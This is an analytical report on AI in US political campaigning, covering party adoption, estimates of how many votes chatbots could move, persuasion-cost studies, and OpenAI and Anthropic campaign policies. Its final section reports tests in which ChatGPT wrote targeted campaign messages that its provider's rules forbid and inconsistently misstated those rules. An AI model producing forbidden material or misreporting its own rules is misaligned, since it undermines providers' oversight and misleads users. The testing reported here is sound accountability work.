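Republicans seem to have adopted AI faster. In the AAPC survey, 64% of Republican consultants used it daily, compared with 49% of Democrats. With about 96 people from each party, the margin of error on this 15-point gap is nearly 14 points, so this survey alone would be weak evidence. But the gap was 16 points in 2025, and Wilson and Santalucia told NPR that Democratic campaigns are more hesitant. Wilson attributes this to Democrats' greater concern about AI's effects on the environment and labor unions.

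The Democratic National Committee has barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allows them to use Gemini for coding, data analysis and other tasks. An official told Axios that the committee allows this because Gemini fits well with its existing tools, and that staff were using AI more in 2026 under this policy.

The rule also covers only the committee's own staff. Democratic candidates and consultants choose their own tools, and many choose the two that the DNC bars:

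| Share using the tool | AAPC, Democrats | AAPC, Republicans | Anchor Change, Democrats | Anchor Change, Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 77% | 67% | 43% | 74% |
| Claude | 45% | 34% | 82% | 58% |
| Grok | 5% | 25% | 4% | 45% |

In both surveys, Grok is mainly a Republican tool and Claude is more popular among Democrats, but the results for ChatGPT differ. Anchor Change surveyed only about 30 people from each party, but the difference between 77% and 43% of Democrats is too large to be due to chance. The two surveys probably reached different kinds of people. AAPC members mostly own or help run consulting firms, while Anchor Change's respondents answered a survey run by newsletter writers who cover political technology.

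Other evidence suggests that Democrats may be less cautious about AI. *Congress spends 88% of its AI budget on ChatGPT* (Stan, 2026) reports that House Democrats spent more on AI from their office budgets than Republicans did, though members may not use that money for campaigning. Higher Ground Labs, a progressive venture fund with a strong interest in AI, has invested $50 million in campaign technology since 2017. Its Republican counterpart, Startup Caucus, had announced a single investment of $50,000 since 2022, according to Schneier on Security.

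The named examples of AI talking to voters are also mostly Democratic: Parsi, Allred, Daniels and the group supporting Taylor. Republicans may be publicizing theirs less, or they may be using AI more for ads and simulated polling. These few cases can't show which explanation is right, but they are a reason not to treat consultants' daily use of AI as a measure of how much each party directs at voters.

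### Outside the United States

Schneier on Security's overview includes several cases from other countries, though they involve activists and unions more than candidates. In 2024, Kenyan protesters built chatbots that explained a controversial finance bill and gave information about government corruption. Like Convos' agent, these chatbots supported a cause by using selected material to answer questions. However, people had to seek them out, so the protesters didn't need to buy a list of phone numbers.

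In Britain, the Public and Commercial Services Union has used AI to let its representatives rehearse recruitment conversations before talking to workers. A campaign could train canvassers the same way and still have people talk to voters. Elite debaters improved after practicing against an AI, which hints that this might help. In Denmark, an artist collective founded the Synthetic Party in 2022 and used an AI model to generate its policy goals, though this was closer to an art project than to an attempt to win votes.

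### After the midterms

After an election in which Republicans suffered heavy losses, Javaid (2026) reported in the NPR article *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads. Deepfake videos had drawn much of the attention during the campaign, including a Republican ad in which an AI-generated James Talarico read out old social media posts. Talarico, a Democrat, won the Texas Senate race.

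Those results are weak evidence about whether AI persuades. An ad can move some voters even if its sponsor finishes far behind, and the party in power often loses midterms for reasons unrelated to advertising. The ads were also mostly video, so their failure would be little evidence of how well LLM-written emails or text conversations persuade.

*Postmortem of AI ads*, an NPR radio report (Javaid, 2026), reports that AI companies gathered data during the midterms that will help them aim future ads at very specific audiences. Texting vendors' conversations are a particularly rich source of such data because voters say in their own words what worries them. But these records don't show who changed their mind, which a vendor would need to know to build a reward model like Hackenburg and colleagues'.

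## How many votes the measured effects could move

We can roughly estimate how many votes a campaign chatbot could win by combining texting vendors' counts of voters who reply with experiments on how far a conversation moves opinion. In most elections the number is small, mainly because few of the people a campaign texts ever hold a conversation. But the estimate depends on several quantities that nobody has measured in a real race.

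### A million texts

A campaign's gain is the product of five numbers:

votes gained = texts sent × share who reply × share of those who converse at length × net share of those who change their vote × share of the changes that last until election day.

Suppose a campaign texts 1,000,000 people. If 10% reply and 10% of those exchange ten or more texts, 10,000 people have a real conversation with the chatbot. Both rates are within the ranges NPR reported for AI texting. If the chatbot wins a net 2 votes per 100 conversations, the campaign gains 200 votes. If only a third of those changes last, as happened with US participants' opinion changes a month after the conversations in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, the campaign gains about 67.

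The 2 in 100 is an assumption, because nobody has measured the figure for voters who answered a campaign's text. It is half the share of US participants in that experiment who reported a changed voting intention (one in 25), and about 15 times the 0.13 per 100 that ordinary contact achieved late in general elections.

Attitude scores don't show how many votes changed. Bailey and Torres note that the pro-Harris chatbot's effect of 3.9 points is a shift on a 100-point preference scale. How many votes that shift would win depends on how many people are near the middle of the scale. If a candidate's opponents were spread evenly from 0 to 49, with 2% at each point, a 4-point shift would move 8% of them to 50 or above. If most were near zero and only 0.2% were at each point just below 50, the same shift would move 0.8%. Committed partisans tend to give ratings near the ends of the scale, so shifting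 their ratings wins few votes.

### Which number matters most

The table starts from the 200 votes before decay and changes one term at a time.

| Term | Low value | Votes | High value | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of recipients who converse at length | 0.1% | 20 | 2% | 400 |
| Net votes won per 100 conversations | 0.13 | 13 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Share of the effect left on election day | 15% | 30 | 100% | 200 |
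| Share left after the opponent's messages | 0% | 0 | 100% | 200 |

The low value for conversations assumes that the 10,000 responses in Wisconsin included every short reply, and that one in ten of those people kept talking. The high value combines the top of both ranges NPR reported. The high value for votes won comes from the Canadian and Polish experiments, and the 15% comes from the follow-up five to ten months after conversations in the UK. The campaign gains 2,000 votes if every term is at its high value, and less than one vote if the first three are at their low values and there are no opposing messages.

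The number of votes won per conversation is the most uncertain term, since its high value is almost 80 times its low one. The share of people who converse has the most room to grow. If 10% of the million recipients conversed instead of 1%, the total would rise from 200 votes to 2,000. To reach 2,000 through better persuasion alone, the chatbot would have to win 20 votes per 100 conversations.

An opponent with a similar chatbot could cancel the gain. If each side wins 200 votes from the other, the result stays the same, even if the two chatbots never talk to the same person.

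### What size of race

Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so 200 switches are worth 400. That sounds as if it would matter most in a small race, but a small race also has fewer people to text. If a campaign texts everyone who will vote, the example's rates shift the margin by 0.04 percentage points regardless of the size of the electorate:

| Votes cast | Change in margin before decay | With a third of the effect left |
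|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 8 | 3 |
| 300,000 | 120 | 40 |
| 6,000,000 | 2,400 | 800 |

George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes out of about 6 million, so an effect this small could decide an election. But the campaign would need a phone number for nearly every voter, an opponent doing nothing similar, and an extraordinarily close race. Local races are more promising because voters often know little about the candidates and hear from fewer campaigns.

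The same texts might do more as plain reminders to vote. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly, study finds* reports that ordinary texts raised turnout in the 2018 midterms by 0.25 percentage points, or 2,500 extra voters per million people. If 80% of them supported the campaign's candidate, the margin would grow by 1,500 votes, nearly four times as much as from the 200 switches. Voters receive more political texts now, so the effect may have shrunk. A campaign could also use a chatbot to encourage its supporters to vote, but even if talking with one raised turnout by 10 percentage points, 10,000 conversations would add only 1,000 voters.

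### The cost of persuading one person

Most experiments on chatbots leave out the cost of getting anyone to talk to them. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated both this cost and the chatbots' persuasive effect, using political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it.

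Two survey experiments measured how readily people accept persuasive arguments. In December 2024, 5,198 Americans either watched an unrelated video, watched a teacher argue that undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition, or talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the same policy. The teacher's three-minute video and the chatbot each raised support by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it identified itself as an AI or pretended to be human.

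The second experiment compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds. Its 5,267 participants considered immigration, transgender people's use of restrooms, or the minimum wage. Claude and the ads increased the share of supporters by almost the same amount, and the standard error of the difference was 1 percentage point. On a five-point scale, the ads had a slightly larger effect.

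The researchers bought ads on Meta's platforms to see whether people would talk to the chatbot outside a survey. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message. When they offered $1 for a conversation, they spent $264.35 on ads and gift cards and got 102. On Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, a conversation cost about $2.39.

For comparison, they estimated the cost of persuading someone with YouTube ads that viewers can't skip. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of an ad's survey effect would survive in the real world. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used 1%, which reduced the lasting effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05. At $50 per 1,000 views, that is $100 per person persuaded. The table adds the result for the median answer.

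| Method | Price | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad, 1% of survey effect | $0.05 per view | 0.05 | $100 |
| YouTube ad, 14% of survey effect | $0.05 per view | 0.7 | $7 |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta users | $3.68 per conversation | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, paid Meta users | $2.64 per conversation | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific users | $2.39 per conversation | 5 | $48 |

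*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports nearly the same comparison from the version since published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, with chatbots at $48 to $75 and traditional methods at $100. Chatbots look cheaper here only because the researchers applied the harshest discount to the ads and none to the chatbots. With the median expert's discount, ads are about seven to ten times cheaper than chatbots.

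Survey effects probably need a smaller discount for chatbots than for ads, since the calculation already includes the cost of finding people willing to talk. But Chen and colleagues found that Prolific participants engaged more with the chatbot than people recruited through Meta, so applying the full survey effect to Meta users likely overstates the chatbot's effect on them.

The researchers call these figures costs per vote, but they measured support for policies, which is much easier to change than candidate choice late in a general election. If conversations won 2 votes per 100 instead of 5, the unpaid Meta conversations would cost $184 per vote. Texting might cost a similar amount. At an assumed 3 cents per text, a million texts would cost $30,000, or $150 for each of the 200 votes, not counting the vendor's fee or any fading of the effect.

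Chen and colleagues conclude that ordinary ads are easier to scale up. Prolific has about 110,000 active US users, so conversations with all of them would persuade only 5,500 people. Their other numbers support the conclusion less clearly. They estimate that showing the Meta ad to 130 million adults would persuade 57,000 people, while a month of YouTube ads reaching 42 million viewers would persuade 21,000. But the YouTube campaign would persuade 294,000 with the median expert's discount.

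The Meta trial also gives an estimate of reach that doesn't come from a vendor. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad offering payment, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. This is close to the 1% in the texting example, even though these users got a dollar and the ad came from a university, which people may trust more than a campaign.

### The missing field trial

As of early December 2026, no published trial from 2025 or 2026 had randomly assigned voters to receive AI texts or calls and then measured turnout or vote choice. Several studies come close. The University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026) describes a randomized experiment with AI conversations on WhatsApp during Brazil's October election, but it measures trust in elections and belief in conspiracy theories. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, 4,300 people talked by phone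 with AI agents that tried to change their political views, not their votes.

Other researchers have tested neutral chatbots that help people understand their ballots. Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested one, BallotBot, in a survey experiment during California's November 2024 election. Their registered plan (*BallotBot*) was to ask participants afterward whether they had voted, which is less reliable than checking public voting records because some people say they voted when they didn't. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot on 5,432 registered voters around the same election, but they measured trust and belief in false election rumors.

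Campaign groups can run controlled trials. Campaigns & Elections' *How a Direct Mail Test in New Jersey Helped Sway Voters* describes one by Eric Wilson's Center for Campaign Innovation, which sent three groups of voters different kinds of turnout mail and sent a fourth group none. According to Scimex, a trial in Texas by Kousser and colleagues tracked turnout for roughly 148,000 voters and surveyed about 6,400.

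A trial of AI texting would have to be larger. With turnout near 50%, detecting an effect of 0.25 percentage points four times out of five takes about 630,000 people in each group, or fewer if the researchers adjust for who voted in past elections. Defend Our Courts' list of 1.1 million people would have been almost big enough if the organization had texted a random half of them.

Persuasion is harder to test this way, because 200 votes per million texts is an average effect of only 0.02 points. Researchers would do better to study only people who talk with the chatbot. It could begin with the same neutral exchange for everyone, then be randomly assigned to argue for the candidate or give only information about when and where to vote. To detect a 2-point difference in vote choice, researchers would need to survey about 9,800 people from each group. Vector's 20,000 to 30,000 conversations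 by July 2026 would have been enough only if about 98% of those people had answered the survey at the low end of that range, or about 65% at the high end.

### Why the effects might grow

One reason to expect larger effects from chatbots is that they can hold ten conversations with every voter, which volunteers can't do. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people come to trust and feel attached to them.

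Cheaper AI would hardly change the cost of persuasion. In the unpaid Meta trial, computing accounted for about 5 cents of the $3.68 cost per conversation, and nearly all the rest went to finding someone willing to talk. Repeated contact can also help only up to a point. Kling and Stratmann found that automated calls before the 2014 midterms produced three extra votes per thousand people called, and that three additional calls raised this to seven, but that too many calls reduced the effect.

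Newer models may also be more persuasive. In Chen and colleagues' 2026 experiments, chatbots were more persuasive than campaign ads, whereas in the 2025 experiments they had no advantage. The researchers attribute the change to recent gains in the models' general capabilities, but the conversations also changed. The chatbot had different instructions and wrote more, with a median of 614 words in the first of the later experiments, up from 281 in the earlier comparison with short ads. Whatever the cause, a chatbot one and a half times as persuasive would move 300 votes in the example instead of 200, and the opponent could use the same model.

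Many more votes could move among voters who seek out a chatbot themselves. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground's California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) cites a poll in which 15% of voters planned to use an AI chatbot to learn about candidates. Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that 10 to 15% of Americans already use one to learn about elections. Among a million voters, 15% is 150,000 people, 15 times as many as converse in the texting example. If 2 in 100 of them changed their vote, 3,000 votes would move.

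But these voters mostly use general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude, and no campaign writes those assistants' instructions. Some voters would switch toward each candidate, so much of the effect would cancel out. In Stanford's experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas, a neutral AI voter guide brought people's choices closer to their policy preferences, which could help or hurt a given candidate.

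Campaigns can still influence what the assistants tell people by supplying the sources the assistants use. In California's primary for governor, chatbots often cited the Secretary of State's page of candidate statements, but of the four candidates tracked by speakers from Higher Ground Labs, which invests in campaign technology, only one had submitted a statement. Higher Ground Labs calls the 15% "a decisive slice in close races," but that would be true only if enough of that group moved in the same direction.

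### Why they might stay small

People who expect little from campaign chatbots often argue that voters won't pay attention to them. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to getting people to act may be reaching them at all, rather than finding the right argument. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns told NPR that campaigns had overused texting, and that AI is "not best used to, like, rescue channels that people already hate." A voter in Cleveland told NPR that she received up to five political texts a day and couldn't tell who had sent them.

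Voters may also dislike the idea of AI outreach. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, a study of 1,800 people in the US and UK, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) report that participants judged outreach more negatively when it tried to persuade and when it used AI. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiment, admitting to being an AI didn't reduce the chatbot's effect. The two findings are compatible because Chen's participants had agreed to take a survey, while a voter who dislikes AI can ignore a campaign's text message.

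Competition will probably lead both sides to adopt whatever works in the long run, but one side may adopt it sooner and have an advantage for an election or two. In a local race where only one side can afford a texting vendor, there may be no opposing chatbot.

The best-supported reason to expect small effects in US general elections is that many voters are already settled partisans. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, David Rand says the shift in the US presidential experiment was a couple of points, which he does not consider a huge effect. Kalla and Broockman's field studies found that contacting voters late in a campaign had almost no effect. The larger shifts in Canada and Poland show that party labels don't always prevent persuasion, but participants in those experiments were paid to talk with a chatbot.

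Chatbots could have a larger effect in primaries and ballot measures. Suppose 2% of voters talk to one side's chatbot about an obscure ballot measure, 10 in 100 of them switch to that side, and the other side has no chatbot. The margin would move by 0.4 percentage points before the effect fades, or 1,200 votes out of 300,000.

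## What providers' policies allow and forbid

The ballot-measure chatbot in that example would break OpenAI's rules even if it told every voter that it was an AI. Anthropic's current rules would allow it if it also kept to the facts and didn't hide who was behind it. Both companies banned such chatbots in mid-2024. OpenAI still restricts campaign messages even when they aren't deceptive, while Anthropic now mainly restricts deception.

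### OpenAI's changing ban

The February 15, 2023 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* listed "Political campaigning or lobbying" among the uses the company did not allow. Earlier guidelines had specifically named fundraising emails, according to *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, a 2023 post on OpenAI's developer forum.

In March 2023, OpenAI replaced the flat ban with a list of prohibited uses. Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* reports that the list included generating campaign materials in high volumes, aiming them at specific demographics, and building campaign chatbots. OpenAI also banned building products for campaigning or lobbying but allowed "grassroots advocacy campaigns," according to Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company's pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics*. Kim Malfacini, who helped create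 the rules, told the New York Times that campaigns could use the tools and that OpenAI was trying to stop only "the scaled use." On that reading, a staffer could ask ChatGPT for one fundraising email, but not for a thousand emails or for one aimed at suburban women in their forties.

By January 2024, OpenAI's wording was broad again. Mozilla Foundation's *Open Source Research & Investigations* quotes a ban on "political campaigning or lobbying, including generating campaign materials" for particular demographics, which made targeted materials one example of a general ban. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) dropped that example and listed "political campaigning" among manipulative and deceptive uses, alongside fraud and scams. Taken literally, this barred a candidate from using ChatGPT to shorten a speech.

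OpenAI supplied a definition in 2026. Under OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a help article, political campaigning means generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" that advocates for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, whether directly or by implication. The article gives examples on both sides of the line:

| Task | OpenAI's rule |
|---|---|
| Draft a speech, script or talking points for a person to deliver | Allowed |
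| Summarize polls and research for internal use | Allowed |
| Write internal memos and plan events | Allowed |
| Create campaign emails, texts or robocalls | Forbidden |
| Write different messages for different groups, even if a person reviews them | Forbidden |
| Decide which voters or donors should get which message | Forbidden |
| Run a chatbot that talks with voters, donors or the media | Forbidden |

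The formal policy is still broader than this. Bernard's *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (June 2026) pointed out that OpenAI objected only to scaled messaging in its election statement, while its policy banned any political campaigning. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since November 20, keeps the ban but links the words "political campaigning" to a help page that defines them. OpenAI can edit that page without issuing a new policy.

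### What counts as scaled

OpenAI doesn't say how many messages make campaigning "scaled." It tells campaigns to ask whether they are building a workflow that creates or adapts scaled messaging, or that automates its distribution. This partly answers the question in the 2023 forum post about whether a firm that writes emails for dozens of campaigns could use GPT if each campaign could. The restrictions apply to every user, including volunteers and firms that work for clients.

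In practice, whether a use is allowed seems to depend on how the words reach voters. A candidate is allowed to read an AI-drafted speech to 20,000 people. A phone script that 200 volunteers read to voters also appears to be allowed, since people deliver it. But the campaign is not allowed to have ChatGPT turn the speech into an email to 500 people.

Other cases are harder to classify. The October update to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) lists "everyday writing" and translation among permitted uses. But translating a leaflet into Spanish also adapts a message for mass distribution to one group of voters. "Everyday writing" may cover only messages like a note to the printer, or it may also include a single email to supporters. A cautious campaign would have to treat anything meant for a mailing list as forbidden.

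The definition also leaves some gaps. A neutral reminder to vote seems to fall outside the ban because it doesn't advocate for anyone, although such reminders may win a campaign more votes than arguments do. If the campaign sends the reminder only to its presumed supporters, OpenAI could call that implied advocacy, and ChatGPT would not be allowed to help choose the recipients.

### Anthropic's shift to deception

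Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), which took effect that September, initially barred businesses from "creating targeted campaigns to influence the outcome of elections or referendums" and from political advocacy generally. It also required businesses with automated chatbots to tell users that they were talking to an AI.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in effect from June, extended the ban to everyone. It barred users from promoting "a particular political candidate, party, issue or position" and from soliciting votes or money for a political entity. This covered far more than campaigns, since a resident who wanted help with a letter supporting a bike lane was also promoting a position.

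Anthropic gave this up a year later. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) announced that from September 15 the company would prohibit political uses only if they were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes, or involved "voter and campaign targeting," which the new policy described as "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data." A campaign could now have Claude write a fundraising email, but not tailor it to each donor using personal data.

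The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* effective November 12, 2026 drops the phrase "or Engage in Targeted Campaign Activities" from the heading of its section on undermining democratic processes. None of the five prohibitions in that section concerns targeting.

A few clauses elsewhere in the policy come close to replacing the old one. Users may not compile personal profiles for sale or disclosure without people's consent, but this applies only when the profiling furthers a use the policy already prohibits. They may not infer people's political opinions from biometric data, which campaigns rarely have. They also may not score people on their "social behavior" without notice or consent. Anthropic could conceivably apply this last clause to a campaign's estimates of who is persuadable, though it is in a section on surveillance and law enforcement. Within these limits and those of privacy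 law, a campaign with a lawfully obtained voter file can apparently have Claude write a separate message for every person in it.

ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, captured the new version on October 21. That version took effect nine days after the midterms, so the targeting ban probably still applied while campaigns were using Claude to seek votes.

The new section on democratic processes is mostly about concealment and falsehood. Users may not:

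- send voters automated calls or messages at scale "that conceal their artificial origin";
- create content or run systems that falsely appear to come from a real candidate or campaign;
- generate false or misleading information about candidates, parties, policies or voting;
- disrupt elections, or use deception or intimidation to keep people from voting.

A separate section of Anthropic's policy forbids concealing who sponsors a message meant to influence public opinion. Anthropic also requires every consumer-facing chatbot to disclose that it is an AI, at least at the start of each chat session or in the product's interface. The chatbot doesn't have to name Claude. A vendor that texts voters has no interface of its own, so it would have to put the notice in the messages. It is less clear whether a new session begins when a voter replies to a thread after three weeks.

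The duty to disclose is also unclear for ordinary emails. Suppose Claude drafts an appeal, a staffer edits it, and the campaign sends it to 50,000 people without mentioning AI. If saying nothing counts as concealing the message's artificial origin, much of what campaigns already do would break the rule. Anthropic probably doesn't mean that, since *An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) lists "creating campaign content" among the legitimate requests that its models should fulfill. The rule makes most sense for messages that software both writes and sends.

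### Other companies

Most other companies have less specific rules for campaigns, judging by Bernard's comparison. Google's election page covers deceptive ads, manipulated media and YouTube, but doesn't discuss particular safeguards against using Gemini to create deceptive content. Meta prohibits using its Llama models for the "creation or promotion of disinformation," but its election statement doesn't mention safeguards for those models. xAI, which makes Grok, has no clear election policy. The search company Perplexity prohibits use for political campaigns.

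The image generator Midjourney is stricter than OpenAI in one respect. According to ConductAtlas, Midjourney users may not make images for political campaigns or to try to influence an election, so even a single poster for a school board candidate would break the rules.

### One chatbot under every policy

Suppose a vendor builds a texting service for a state senate candidate. A staffer sends the first text, which names the campaign and invites the voter to ask an AI assistant about the candidate. The voter asks about property taxes, and the assistant answers in the candidate's favor.

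| Policy | Is this chatbot allowed? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2026 | No |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | No |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | No |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Probably, if it didn't use personal data to target voters |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Yes, if it is honest about being an AI, its sponsor and the facts |
| Google | Unclear from its election page |
| Meta's Llama | Apparently, if it doesn't spread disinformation |
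| xAI | No clear rule |
| Perplexity | No |

OpenAI would still forbid the individualized messages even if the staffer approved every reply before it went out and the chatbot disclosed that it was an AI. The vendor could ask for an exception, which OpenAI may grant to specific partners case by case, though the example it gives is national security. OpenAI doesn't require advance approval for applications that merely build a model into a product, so the policy wouldn't require the vendor to describe the service to OpenAI before launch.

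A vendor that switched to an open-weight model would escape these restrictions but might be limited in how it trained the replacement. OpenAI forbids customers from using its models' outputs to train a substitute, so the vendor could not use conversations that GPT had written.

Anthropic's ban on false or misleading political information contains no exception for honest mistakes. Instructions that make a chatbot more persuasive can also make it less accurate, so a campaign that followed the research on persuasion could break the rule without anyone intending to lie. To comply, the vendor would probably have to limit the chatbot to claims that someone had checked, and accept shorter and perhaps less convincing answers.

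If an outside group like Defend Our Courts in Wisconsin ran its assistant on Claude under the November 2026 rules, it would have to make sure voters didn't mistake the assistant for the candidate's own.

### Why the companies restrict campaigns

OpenAI has given different reasons for keeping campaign applications off its platform. Malfacini told the Washington Post in 2023 that the company had originally seen politics as an area of "heightened risk" and didn't want to "wade into those waters." Before the 2024 elections, OpenAI (2024) said more specifically that it was still trying to understand how effective its tools might be for personalized persuasion, and would not allow campaign applications "until we know more."

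Newer research doesn't fit OpenAI's restrictions very well. If the concern is persuasive power, the experiments support restricting chatbots much more strongly than they support restricting emails tailored to groups of voters.

By 2026, OpenAI was arguing instead that its limits give the public, civil society and governments time to adapt to AI. That aim is reasonable, since voters have barely begun to encounter campaign chatbots and one side could gain an advantage before the other catches up. But OpenAI has not said what would count as having adapted, so no result would show that it should lift the ban, whereas experiments could answer the question raised by its 2024 reason.

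Anthropic first justified its broad ban by citing the unknown risks of AI-generated content. It changed course after users told it that the ban was also blocking policy research, civic education and political writing. It now treats open advocacy as legitimate and lying as the problem. The evidence partly supports this approach, because inaccurate claims are a well-documented fault of persuasive chatbots. But the approach doesn't address the possibility that even honest persuasion could give a campaign an unfair advantage if only one side could afford to do it on a large scale.

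### Objections to the bans

Republican strategist Eric Wilson thinks OpenAI's lines are arbitrary. He told the Washington Post, in an article quoted by Slashdot, that OpenAI lets a campaign work out its early-childhood education plan with ChatGPT but forbids it to have ChatGPT write a post advertising the plan. OpenAI could answer that a policy memo doesn't mislead voters, and that public distribution is easier to identify than a bad motive. This is a good defense of the rule on automated texting but a poor one of the rule on single posts, because a campaign can ask for a speech on early-childhood education, which OpenAI allows, and paste a paragraph of it into a post.

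The ban on emails and ads also hurts small campaigns more. A Senate candidate has copywriters, while a candidate for county commissioner may write every appeal alone, and AI seems to help weak writers most. Katie Harbath, the consultant behind the Anchor Change survey, told the Post that not using AI in "voter-facing materials" can be a huge disadvantage. OpenAI replies that help with research, planning and paperwork frees people to spend more time with voters. That is true, but this help doesn't replace the work of writing emails.

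On the other hand, a small campaign might benefit if nobody could run chatbots or test hundreds of AI-written ads on thousands of people, since both cost money. A rule that allowed drafting but kept the ban on automated conversations would answer most of this objection. OpenAI's March 2023 list was close to such a rule. How much a campaign loses by obeying the present rule depends on whether its rivals also obey it, which depends on enforcement.

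Another objection to banning campaign use is that campaigning is political speech, which democracies protect more strongly than almost any other kind. The First Amendment restrains the government, not companies, so a US provider such as OpenAI is generally free to refuse this business. A refusal also doesn't silence candidates, who can write their emails by hand or use Claude. But if every leading provider adopted the wording Anthropic used in 2024, people could get no help from the best models in arguing for any political position, and those who write poorly or in a second language would lose the most.

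It is also odd for private companies to decide how candidates may address voters, and their record of doing so doesn't inspire much confidence. According to the forum post, OpenAI revised its rules in 2023 after a New York Times reporter contacted it. The changelog in its usage policy runs from February 2023 to January 2024 but has no entry for that year's narrowing of the rules. Bernard notes that critics on the right also accuse the companies of building models biased against conservatives, which makes any election policy politically fraught.

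A company that sells a model has to decide what customers may do with it, even if it decides to have no rule, as xAI seems to have done. OpenAI presents its ban as a stopgap while norms develop. It supports two federal bills, one against deceptive AI content about candidates and one on guidance for election offices, but neither would settle whether a campaign may run an openly labeled chatbot. Until a legislature does, the companies could at least publish each policy change with a date and a reason, and consult campaigns beforehand, as Wilson has asked OpenAI to do.

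A ban by one company may also send campaigns to another. Semafor predicted in 2023 that other firms would gladly help clients influence politics with the same kind of AI. OpenAI can still reasonably decline to take part, but its argument about buying time is weaker if campaigns use another company's model in the meantime. Political consultants' use of Claude rose sharply between the two AAPC surveys, a period in which Anthropic lifted its ban on advocacy, which hints that some campaigns have switched. But consultants' use of Gemini rose too, so they may just have been trying more tools.

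## Evidence on whether the policies are enforced

A campaign that obeys OpenAI's ban on campaign messages is at a disadvantage if its rivals can safely ignore the ban, and so far they mostly seem able to. In tests from 2023 to 2026, ChatGPT wrote messages that the policy forbids, though by September 2026 it was refusing some of them. There are only two well-known cases of OpenAI acting against firms in US politics, and both firms had put their products in public view. Anthropic has published more figures, but its test scores mainly cover deception, and a candidate's fundraising email usually isn't deceptive.

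A provider can enforce its policy by making the model refuse requests that violate it. It can also review an account's activity, then warn, restrict or ban the customer. Anyone with a subscription can test for refusals, but outsiders learn about penalties only if the provider or the customer mentions them.

### Asking ChatGPT to break the rules

The Washington Post tested ChatGPT in August 2023, five months after OpenAI banned campaign materials aimed at particular demographics. According to Engadget, the reporters asked for a message encouraging suburban women in their 40s to vote for Trump and an argument to persuade a city dweller in their 20s to vote for Biden. ChatGPT immediately wrote both, promising economic growth, jobs and a safe environment for the reader's family in the pro-Trump message and listing policies that help young people in cities in the pro-Biden one.

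Kim Malfacini of OpenAI told the Post that the company didn't want its safeguards to accidentally block acceptable material, such as a disease-prevention campaign or a small business's marketing. Avoiding that is difficult when a request is vague, but this doesn't explain these two failures, because each request named a candidate and a group of voters.

OpenAI was also working on a classifier to flag requests for large volumes of text that seemed related to elections or lobbying, as it had told Semafor that spring. Even a good classifier of this kind might not have flagged the Post's requests, which were only two short messages.

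Jesse McCrosky, a researcher working with the Mozilla Foundation, ran a similar test on January 15, 2024, the day OpenAI published its plans for that year's elections. McCrosky used an ordinary ChatGPT Plus subscription and produced ads about the US election for several imaginary voters in about five minutes. The model complied with plain requests, so McCrosky concluded that OpenAI had probably not trained or instructed it to refuse them.

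McCrosky acknowledged that OpenAI, which had not responded when McCrosky wrote up the test, might still review the conversations and act later. But a test like this is a poor way to find out whether OpenAI penalizes accounts later. A few ads are a minor violation, and Mozilla warned in a footnote that punishing researchers would look bad. That gave OpenAI a reason to leave the account alone even if it noticed the violation.

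The Post tried again in 2026, with mixed results. In late July and early August, its reporters asked ChatGPT for fundraising texts aimed at moms on behalf of a female veteran running for office. ChatGPT wrote several, according to the excerpts on Slashdot, but declined when the reporters repeated the request around the start of September. When they asked for an email soliciting donations to a specific candidate, ChatGPT sometimes wrote it, then refused the same request later that day.

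ChatGPT's refusal to write the texts could mean that OpenAI had improved its safeguards over the summer, or it could be chance. If ChatGPT refused this request half the time in both months, there would be a one-in-four chance of a success in August followed by a refusal in September. The emails show that its answers could vary that much within a day. Repeating each request 20 times would have distinguished these explanations, because a model that refused half the time would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of giving 20 identical answers in a row.

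In its refusal, ChatGPT objected only to aiming the messages at a demographic group and offered to help with general fundraising language. OpenAI's current rule also forbids untargeted campaign texts, so this explanation is closer to the policy's January 2024 wording. A model's account of its own rules isn't always reliable, but a staffer who believed this one would conclude that an untargeted fundraising text was allowed.

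The inconsistent answers about emails are easier to excuse, since the model usually can't tell whether an email will go to one donor or to a list of 50,000. The texts for moms are a clearer violation because the request named a group of voters.

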